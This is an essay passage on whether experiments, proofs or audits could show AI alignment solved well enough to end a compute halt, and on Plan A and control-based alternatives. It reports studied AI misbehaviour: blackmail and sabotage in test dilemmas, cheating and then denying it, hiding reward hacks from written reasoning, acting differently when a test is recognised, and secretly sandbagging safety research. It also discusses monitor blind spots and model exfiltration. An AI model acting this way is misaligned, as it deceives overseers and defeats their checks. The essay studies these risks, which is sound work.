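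In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but argue that developers could still build provably safe systems by starting with components proved safe and combining them only in ways proved to preserve safety. This would yield infinitely many provably safe systems, though most AI systems would remain impossible to classify as safe or unsafe.

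Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that runs an approval function on each output before it leaves the system and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default answer. Every output then satisfies the function, whatever goals the neural network inside has. The filter works only if the network always finishes its calculation, which developers can ensure by limiting the number of steps. But Melo and colleagues admit that writing the approval function is the main practical difficulty. The function would have to recognise every harmful output, including instructions whose effects appear years later, so the filter needs the same missing specification.

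In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that people may be able to verify one fixed, finite system, but he is more concerned with systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that no general algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that an automatic guarantee can last only if the system has stopped changing what it does. A second AI could supervise the first, but somebody would then have to verify the supervisor.

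This result also concerns general algorithms, so it allows exceptions. Developers could build a system that accepts a change to itself only if the change is proven to preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita says this sacrifices generality, because the system would have to reject good changes that nobody could prove safe. J might gladly accept that. But J couldn't certify a system once and then let its developer keep training it without further checks.

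### How much computing would verification take?

Real computers have limited memory, unlike the idealised machines in Rice's theorem, so in principle an inspector could test a system on every possible input. But an input of only 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰¹. Melo and colleagues suggest that something like 2⁸⁰ steps might be manageable.

Methods that avoid trying every input also have limits. Großmann lists results showing that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues shows that verification is even harder for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models.

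Verification also gets harder when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows this for networks with only four numbers in each layer. Verification is already NP-hard under a tight limit on the number of rounds, and becomes much harder as the limit loosens. Without any limit, no algorithm can do it in every case. An AI agent works in a loop, feeding the results of each action back into the model, so a guarantee about a single answer doesn't automatically extend to the agent.

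All these results describe worst cases, as Großmann acknowledges, and a developer may be able to design a system that is much easier to verify. The difficulty for J is that developers train today's networks without learning why they work. An engineer who writes an adding program knows why it adds correctly and can turn that reason into a proof, but a developer who has just trained a network has no comparable explanation to start from.

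### World model, specification and verifier

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose building AI only in forms that people can prove safe. According to Finke's summary in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), they would extract the algorithm that a trained network has learned and attach a computer-checkable proof that it meets the safety requirements. Depending on the requirement, the proof might rule out harmful output or put a limit on its probability. Finke considers such proofs as one possible milestone for relaxing a halt.

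The extraction step would require developers to understand trained networks much better than they do now. The advantage of the approach is that nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Even a deceptive AI could write it, as long as the checker is sound.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro called this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" and divided it into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

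J would need the statement "for every situation *e* in E, what the system M does in *e* leads to no outcome in B". The specification defines B, and the world model defines E and what "leads to" means.

The value of such a proof is easier to judge for a much simpler machine, such as a computer that controls the gate of a dam. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 metres. According to the world model, at most 50 cubic metres of water flow in each second, and the open gate lets out 80. The computer opens the gate whenever the level reaches 95 metres. From then on, more water leaves than enters, so the level cannot rise further. The proof takes two lines, and a computer could check it instantly.

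One winter a storm brings in 120 cubic metres of water a second, and the dam overflows. The proof is correct, but the world model is wrong. Another year the inflow stays below 50 and the gate opens as planned, but the released water floods a village downstream. Both the proof and the model are correct, but the specification leaves out the village.

The engineers could make more cautious assumptions, for example that up to 500 cubic metres a second might flow in. A world model only has to set limits that contain the truth, so the approach doesn't need a perfect simulation of the world, as some people think it does. But the present gate could not handle 500 cubic metres a second, so the engineers would have to build a bigger one or give up the proof. With an AI, assumptions broad enough to cover everything that might happen may make it impossible to prove any useful system safe.

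Superintelligence makes the modelling problem far worse, because the model would have to cover people, companies, other AI systems and technologies that the AI might invent. Some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. The same knowledge becomes dangerous when a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. Großmann also points out that a group of AI systems can cause harm even if each one is aligned, so proofs about individual systems would not be enough.

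Recent progress has helped mainly with the third part. Now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to argue that proofs about AI would be too long for anyone to write or check. But the hypothesis is about numbers, so the proof needed no model of the physical world. Faster proof-writing would let researchers try many more specifications and discover sooner which ones no system can meet, but it would not show them that a specification had left something out, such as the village.

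The approach looks most promising for narrow systems in surroundings that engineers understand well. J could use it to grant exceptions to a halt, such as one for a program that can only control a chemical plant. To end the halt, J would need a specification and a world model that cover general-purpose AI, and a proof cannot establish that either is right. J would also need observations of how real AI systems behave to check the assumptions behind the proof.

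## Could experiments on AI models show that alignment is solved?

A proof would cover every case, but it would need a specification and a world model that nobody has. J could rely on experiments instead. Testers would give an AI system thousands of tasks, including some it could finish more easily by lying or breaking a rule, and count how often it misbehaved. Such tests are good at exposing faults, because a single lie proves that a system sometimes lies. But J needs evidence that serious faults are absent or extremely rare, which is much harder to get.

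### How much a clean record can establish

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks. If the tasks are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* is large, this chance falls to 5% at about

*p* = 3/*n*

After *n* tasks without a failure, J can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand tasks without a failure would put the limit at about one in a thousand. For a limit of one in a million, J would need about three million.

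Software can run and mark three million tests. The main obstacle is that a system that handles a billion tasks a day could meet this limit and still fail a thousand times a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a wrong train time, but J cannot accept even one failure that is a permanent loss of control.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet later. Suppose the testers left out a kind of situation that makes up 1% of real situations. The tests provide no evidence of how the system behaves in those, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 1% even after three billion perfect results. To keep the limit at one in a million, J would have to know that the tests had missed fewer than one in a million real situations, but there is no way to count the situations nobody has thought of.

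For the same reason, the limit no longer applies when conditions change. If a taxi firm's drivers cover three million miles in Arizona without a crash, the firm has learned little about how they would drive on ice in Norway. An AI developer changes the conditions whenever it retrains a system, connects it to a bank account or sells it to a new kind of customer.

Testers also have to notice the failures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. An inspector who relied on the models' answers would have missed many of the failures.

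### How far a pass should change J's mind

Even a well-designed test can pass a bad system, so J has to consider how likely a false claim is to pass. Suppose J thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has solved alignment, and that a system would pass the test 95% of the time if the developer had solved it and 30% of the time if not. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true, and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 false claims, 270 would pass. Only 95 of the 365 passing claims, or 26%, would be true, so a claim that passed would still probably be false.

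A failure would be far more informative. Only 5 true claims would fail, compared with 630 false ones, so the probability that the claim is true would drop from 10% to less than 1%.

J would gain very little by making the test kinder to good systems. Even if every true claim passed, a pass would raise the probability only to 27%. The number to reduce is the 30%:

| Chance that a false claim passes | Probability that alignment is solved, after a pass |
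|---|---|
| 30% | 26% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 3% | 78% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers can estimate the chance that a misaligned model passes an audit by making some models misaligned on purpose and counting how many pass. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of this type to compare auditing methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, which collects records of evasive behaviour that exploits blind spots in the systems that monitor AI models. But a deliberately misaligned model may be easier or harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident, and researchers have no misaligned superintelligence on which to test their audits.

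J could also run more tests. If each gave independent evidence, five passes in a row would raise the probability from 10% to 97%. But the tests may share a weakness. Suppose two thirds of the undeserved passes come from systems that would pass any test of this type, perhaps because they recognise that they are being tested. The probability could then never rise above about 36%, however many tests J added. To lower the 30%, J has to find out why bad systems pass.

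### Training on examples like the test

One reason is that the developer has trained the system on something very similar. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases.

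They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and refused it, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

By these scores, the developers had almost fixed the problem. But Kutasov and colleagues also used separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour, and found that training on cases like the test had not reduced misalignment in those audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

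Broader training worked better. One model was trained on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. It matched the best score on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much training text, and it also did better on an older version of the audit. Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail in particular.

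The same pattern appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same group of tests. J could not have told the two models apart by their blackmail scores, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Even if J kept its test secret, the test would become less informative with repeated use. A developer that submits ten versions of a system and keeps the one with the best score has begun to fit the system to the test, even if nobody there has seen the questions. Kutasov and colleagues value their blackmail test partly because it is so unlike the rest of their training data. It would lose that value if developers used it to choose all their methods.

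J would also need to know about earlier stages of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents, and an inspector who checked only the final stage would have found no difference in their training.

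### A drop in the wrong number

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives inspectors something to check besides the answer. But the reasoning is useful only if it continues to reflect what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the reasoning became less reliable.

The run concerned reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of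 hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how many hacks there were, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. An inspector who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and reported an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause. Google's researchers found the problem because they could examine the solutions directly. In less clearly defined work, such as safety research, J might have no separate record to compare with the reasoning.

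### Models that recognise a test

A model can also pass an alignment test by behaving differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how Anthropic found this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment score was 0%. Researchers then identified a pattern in its internal numbers that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the score rose to 8%, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of related work. The 0% score therefore depended at least partly on the model recognising the test, though the true rate in ordinary use might be neither 0% nor 8%, because the subtraction could have disturbed other things as well.

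Anthropic has since looked for this in newer models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internals reviews each record of an audit, and a judge then scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. J would need to know the direction and size of that change to correct a test score.

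It isn't obvious whether safety tests make models look safer or less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. In a separate experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one both changed its success rate substantially, but in opposite directions.

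A small experiment on Anthropic's models gave a different result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often each model took a tempting shortcut in a task, with and without a statement that the task belonged to a test of behaviour. With the statement, the rate fell only from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% for its successor, Fable 5.2. The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. They may also be compatible with OpenAI's findings, since the statement hinted at what the test was measuring.

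Fable 5.2 looked far better than earlier models on the author's wider benchmark, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it exploited weaknesses in the marking on an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 had improved mainly at avoiding shortcuts that looked like traps.

J could not avoid the problem by testing only systems from other countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly as much as American models.

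All this undermines the rule of three, which requires test tasks that resemble real ones. A test task stops resembling real ones once the model can tell them apart and behaves differently as a result. Three million more tests of the same type would make J more certain only about how the model behaves in tests.

### From a weak system to one that nobody could correct

Even if testers solved this problem and could measure exactly how today's models behave in ordinary use, J would still have to predict how a much more capable system would behave. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully go rogue in it. The AI has to behave well in those situations, but testers can't create a real one because they might not be able to undo a failure. They have to collect evidence from safe inputs and infer how the AI would behave on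 dangerous ones.

A bank faces a milder version of this with a new clerk. It can watch the clerk handle petty cash for a year and find nothing missing, but it then has to decide whether to hand over the vault key. The clerk may be honest, or may have seen no point in stealing twenty pounds, and the petty cash records would look the same either way.

Testers could build a fake vault, a situation in which taking over seems possible but isn't. The test is useful if the system believes the situation is real. But the most capable systems, which J is most worried about, are also the most likely to realize it is fake.

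Abilities can also change quickly from one model to the next. Someone who had tested only Fable 5.1 on peralice's task would have concluded that telling a model about a test makes almost no difference, and would have been wrong about the next version. If J tested systems trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and then allowed one trained with 10²⁷, it would be relying on a prediction across a far bigger gap.

Kutasov and colleagues write that their auditing can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action, and that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable. Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned. He said that if he had to choose between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human, he would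 probably pick the model's, but he was still very worried about alignment in the future.

### Can the evidence build up?

Optimists can reply that J doesn't have to jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP based on one test. Developers release a new model every few months, each somewhat more capable than the last. Researchers can use each release to test the predictions they made from earlier models. If the same training methods keep working, and researchers keep predicting correctly where those methods will fail, J has good reason to trust the next prediction.

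Some of the evidence is encouraging. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If cheating on minor tasks is a bad sign, then less cheating is a good sign, though a weaker one, because a model can stop cheating for several reasons, including that it has become better at spotting traps.

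The record is also short. If J treats each new generation as one trial of whether the old methods still work, then after twenty successes in a row, J could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 15%, by the rule of three. J would need to understand why the methods work to be much more confident than that.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might supply some of that understanding. In the Bayesian example, suppose that inspecting the system's internals caught two thirds of the undeserved passes and never rejected a good system. The rate of undeserved passes would fall from 30% to 10%, and a pass would raise the probability that the system is good to 51% instead of 26%.

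Researchers have tools that do part of this job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal numbers in English, and a third copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a detector for a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has an interest in such results.

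These tools address the weakness that Google's run exposed because they don't depend on what a model writes. But the training that produces the English descriptions doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so researchers have to confirm the descriptions by other methods. If developers trained a model until the detector stopped reacting, they could not be sure whether they had removed the reward hacking or only the signal that the detector picks up.

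A complete account of how a large model works would be much stronger evidence, but two leading teams have turned away from seeking one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic from trying to fully understand neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

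One of Lindsey's reasons is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Inspecting models' internals is therefore becoming more necessary, because the easier method of reading their written reasoning is working less well.

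Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found particular methods that did carry over to the situations they measured. But if Anthropic's training often fails to carry over to other situations with the same model, J has little reason to assume it will carry over to a far more capable one.

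Researchers may get better at predicting which methods carry over to stronger models, and they can check their predictions each time someone trains one. They couldn't do this during a compute halt, because nobody could train the next model.

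## Can a halt produce the solution it waits for?

A halt gives researchers time. Alignment research also needs people, money, computing power for experiments and AI models worth studying, and a halt may reduce the supply of all of these. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for example, do a lot of research on their own models, and they might pay for less of it if they could no longer train and sell new ones.

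A longer halt can make up for a shortage of researchers. Suppose that solving alignment takes 10,000 researcher-years. A field of 500 people would finish in twenty years, and if the halt drove half of them into other work, the rest would finish in forty. But extending the halt wouldn't help if the solution depends on evidence that can come only from an experiment on a more capable AI than the halt allows.

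Researchers would still have plenty to study during a halt. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and train them further, up to a cap of 10²³ FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training a trillion-parameter model on 30 million more tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/500 of the cap. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on older Claude models. Researchers could do similar work throughout a halt, but they couldn't find out whether the results carry over to a stronger model.

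### How long does a cap on computing hold?

A long wait helps only if the halt keeps working. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, then after *t* years a run of *C* operations will achieve what once took

*C* × 3ᵗ

After five years the multiplier is 243. A developer who stayed at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a system that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the halt began.

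To hold ability constant, the treaty's governing bodies would have to keep lowering the cap, which would fall below 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years. Runs that small need no approval or monitoring under the treaty. Anyone could keep 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility and complete such a run in about a week. After about six and a half years, a home computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could do the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in a hundred days. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

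Chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a given ability each year to about a quarter of what it was the year before, so a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $11,000 in five years.

Newer estimates of the gain in training efficiency are mostly higher than threefold a year, and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain from later models that match earlier ones with less computation. Its median is about tenfold a year, but individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60-fold figure from one way of weighting similar data. *The least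 understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Total gain after five years | Time until 10²² FLOP achieves what takes 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 32-fold | 6.6 years |
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 243-fold | 4.2 years |
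| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 100,000-fold | 2 years |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | About 310 million-fold | 1.2 years |

These figures may exaggerate how fast developers would progress under a cap, because they come from years when training runs kept growing, and some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In experiments described by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of better algorithms may have made runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips over a similar period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP has doubled about every 13 months, compared with 8 months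 in an earlier estimate that did not account for scale.

This is reassuring about home computers but less so about runs at the cap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is at least a million times larger than any of these, so it could still benefit from many improvements that need scale. For example, export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about an eleventh of the chip-hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best in large runs.

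Better data may explain much of the recent progress, and a cap on computing does little to stop developers from improving their data. One technique is to train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of the computation. If people can still use the strongest models trained before the halt, developers can use them to train new ones, unless the treaty forbids it.

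AI may also speed up the research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI needs less and less compute for the research tasks it can already do and also takes over tasks that only people could do. Both have to happen fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

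Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for training or experiments holds research back. A compute halt is meant to cause such a shortage, so the 49% is not a forecast for a world under a halt. The estimate is still some evidence that freezing the number of chips might not stop AI progress if AI running on those chips can do the research.

### Restricting research as well as computing

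Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms too, partly because efficiency is steadily improving. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and they expect little warning before the next jump of that size. They also worry that somebody will find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less computing power.

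Governments would enforce the restriction by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows.

The restriction could also hold back alignment research. If a researcher finds a way to make models notice mistakes in their own reasoning, the models may become more honest and more capable, and an official would have to decide whether to allow the work. Raemon's *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, a forum post comparing a halt with a slow build-up, points out that people could argue about whether such a ban covers even interpretability.

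The ban might still be worthwhile. If it cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to 20% but also halved the speed of alignment research, it would take about 25 years, instead of 4.2, before 10²² FLOP could do what takes 10²⁴ today. Even at half speed, alignment researchers would get about three times as much done by then as they would without the ban. But if the ban slowed both kinds of research equally, alignment researchers would get no more done before the cap became ineffective, and the halt would only postpone the danger.

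### A long shutdown or a slow build-up

The main alternative to a long shutdown is to keep building stronger AI, but slowly. *AI 2040 Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan year by year, in a scenario where the American government makes wise choices and everyone else behaves realistically. Larsen, Dean and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, aim to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

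The United States and China would first move almost all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger systems there, under a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

Supporters of Plan A say that the treaty by Scher and colleagues lacks a real exit plan. The treaty suggests conditions for ending the halt, but these critics want to know how researchers would meet them. They also argue that researchers need more than time, because stronger models would be better research assistants and better subjects for experiments. In their view, the treaty would slow the research needed for a safe exit.

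Those who favour a long shutdown reply that an international body could approve new projects once developers produce credible safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The people in charge by then would know more than anyone drafting rules today. In the meantime, alignment researchers who needed a large experiment could ask for an exception.

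This is a reasonable defence of leaving the final rules open, but it doesn't explain where the safety cases would come from. Plan A's supporters add that once the body began approving stronger systems, the world would be following something like Plan A anyway. They would accept a safety case based on control, meaning people can stop a system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. This is a much easier test than whether researchers have solved alignment. But a government would have to apply it again each time it raised the limit, and it might not work for a superintelligence.

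Much of the disagreement is about whether any AI is strong enough to help a lot with alignment but weak enough to control. In an exchange under *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost*, one person's best guess was that AI becomes dangerous before it speeds up research much. Another replied that models are improving at programming and mathematics faster than they are becoming misaligned or able to commit sabotage unnoticed.

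Today's models show that an AI can be useful for research without being able to take over the world, but they don't show how capable AI can become while that remains true. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, if control methods fail before AI reaches the level where the roadmap would pause, continuing to that level probably carries a substantial risk of AI takeover. The roadmap assumes much less time than Plan A would provide, so its assessment of the risk doesn't directly apply to Plan A.

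Soares doubts that the extra research would lead to the right answer. He expects people who work with AIs on alignment to "converge on wrong answers" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, 2026). He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to give up on building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. But he called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

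The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* piece *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* calls the current approach to AI a dead end for alignment, however well it works for increasing ability. If that is right, experiments on ever stronger models of the same kind would mostly reveal more problems, and researchers would do better to spend the time on a different approach. But a long shutdown would deprive them of their most useful evidence if the claim is wrong.

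### Would an agreement last long enough?

Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives several reasons for not waiting half a century. He wrote some of the scenario, though he isn't one of its named authors. His biggest worry is that the deal would collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the US-Russian START treaties lasted a few decades. A country might also hide about 1.5% of its chips. The scenario estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

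Alexander also expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university laboratory build dangerous AI, and that inspectors could then no longer enforce any deal. And the longer people wait, the longer they face other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

A shutdown that collapsed could waste much of the time it had gained. A commenter on Raemon's post argued that development might then race through the remaining stages with about as much risk as before. Elections, deaths of leaders, hidden data centres and more efficient software could each cause such a collapse. The commenter's argument is strong against a shutdown that only delays development. It is weaker if researchers learn something important in the meantime, or if governments use the time to prepare for a slow restart.

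Plan A could also collapse, and because it keeps adding chips, far more computing power would then be available for a race. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two possible remedies. Each country could control switches that disable its rival's new chips, or each could put its data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

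Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that neither side is likely to carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres in response, China could expect to lose its own, which would immediately harm its citizens and companies. The United States could also copy its models and algorithms somewhere safe before the attack. China might therefore prefer to race, and if American leaders expected this, the threat would not deter them.

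Even the scenario's supporters don't think a slow build-up would be safe. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 7% risk of AI takeover under an earlier version of Plan A, compared with 75% if almost nobody made an effort to prevent it. A 7% risk would still be far too high for a judge who shared Russell's standard of safety.

### Waiting for cleverer people

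Many supporters of a long shutdown hope that more intelligent humans will solve alignment. Such people would share ordinary human feelings to a degree that nobody can assume of an AI.

The difficulty with enhancing human intelligence is how long it would take. A commenter on Raemon's post noted that parents have already had children after embryo selection that might raise intelligence very slightly, but doubted that a shutdown would last until people with a much larger advantage had grown up. Even if doctors had an effective method today, the children would need about 25 years to become researchers. Enhancing adults would be faster, but it would probably require major advances in gene editing and in delivering the edits to the brain.

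If training efficiency improved threefold every year for 25 years, the total gain would be about 850 billion-fold. This extrapolation isn't a literal forecast, but it shows how much the strategy depends on restricting research. To keep the gain below 100-fold over the same period, the restriction would have to hold efficiency growth to about 20% a year.

More intelligent researchers might find a solution other people had missed. J would still need a reason to believe them, and might not understand the argument. The researchers could help by looking for a simpler explanation, or by turning part of the argument into a proof a computer could check. But if they disagreed, less intelligent officials would have to choose between experts whose work they couldn't follow.

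### Who would check an AI's alignment research?

AI systems might provide the extra intelligence much sooner. Scher and colleagues think this could work but wouldn't rely on it. The first systems with human-level abilities may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get honest work out of unaligned ones.

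Plan A relies on control at this stage. Alexander describes guards who search people for USB drives, AIs from other companies and countries that watch everything the systems do, and network connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades. Sending a 10-terabyte model at about 85 kilobits a second, for example, would take thirty years. That connection could still carry about 10,000 characters of text a second, far more than anyone could read.

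These precautions make it harder for an AI to escape, but they can't stop people from believing a bad theory it gives them. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years of AI work on alignment. If 10,000 people spent ten years checking 10 billion researcher-years of it, each would have to cover 100,000 years of AI work per year, so AIs would have to do most of the checking too.

Recent models give some reason to worry about this. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research. The same month, Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Either a system that deliberately does poor research or one that honestly overrates its work could lead J to end the halt too early. Having AIs from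 several companies check the work would help, but less if they all learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

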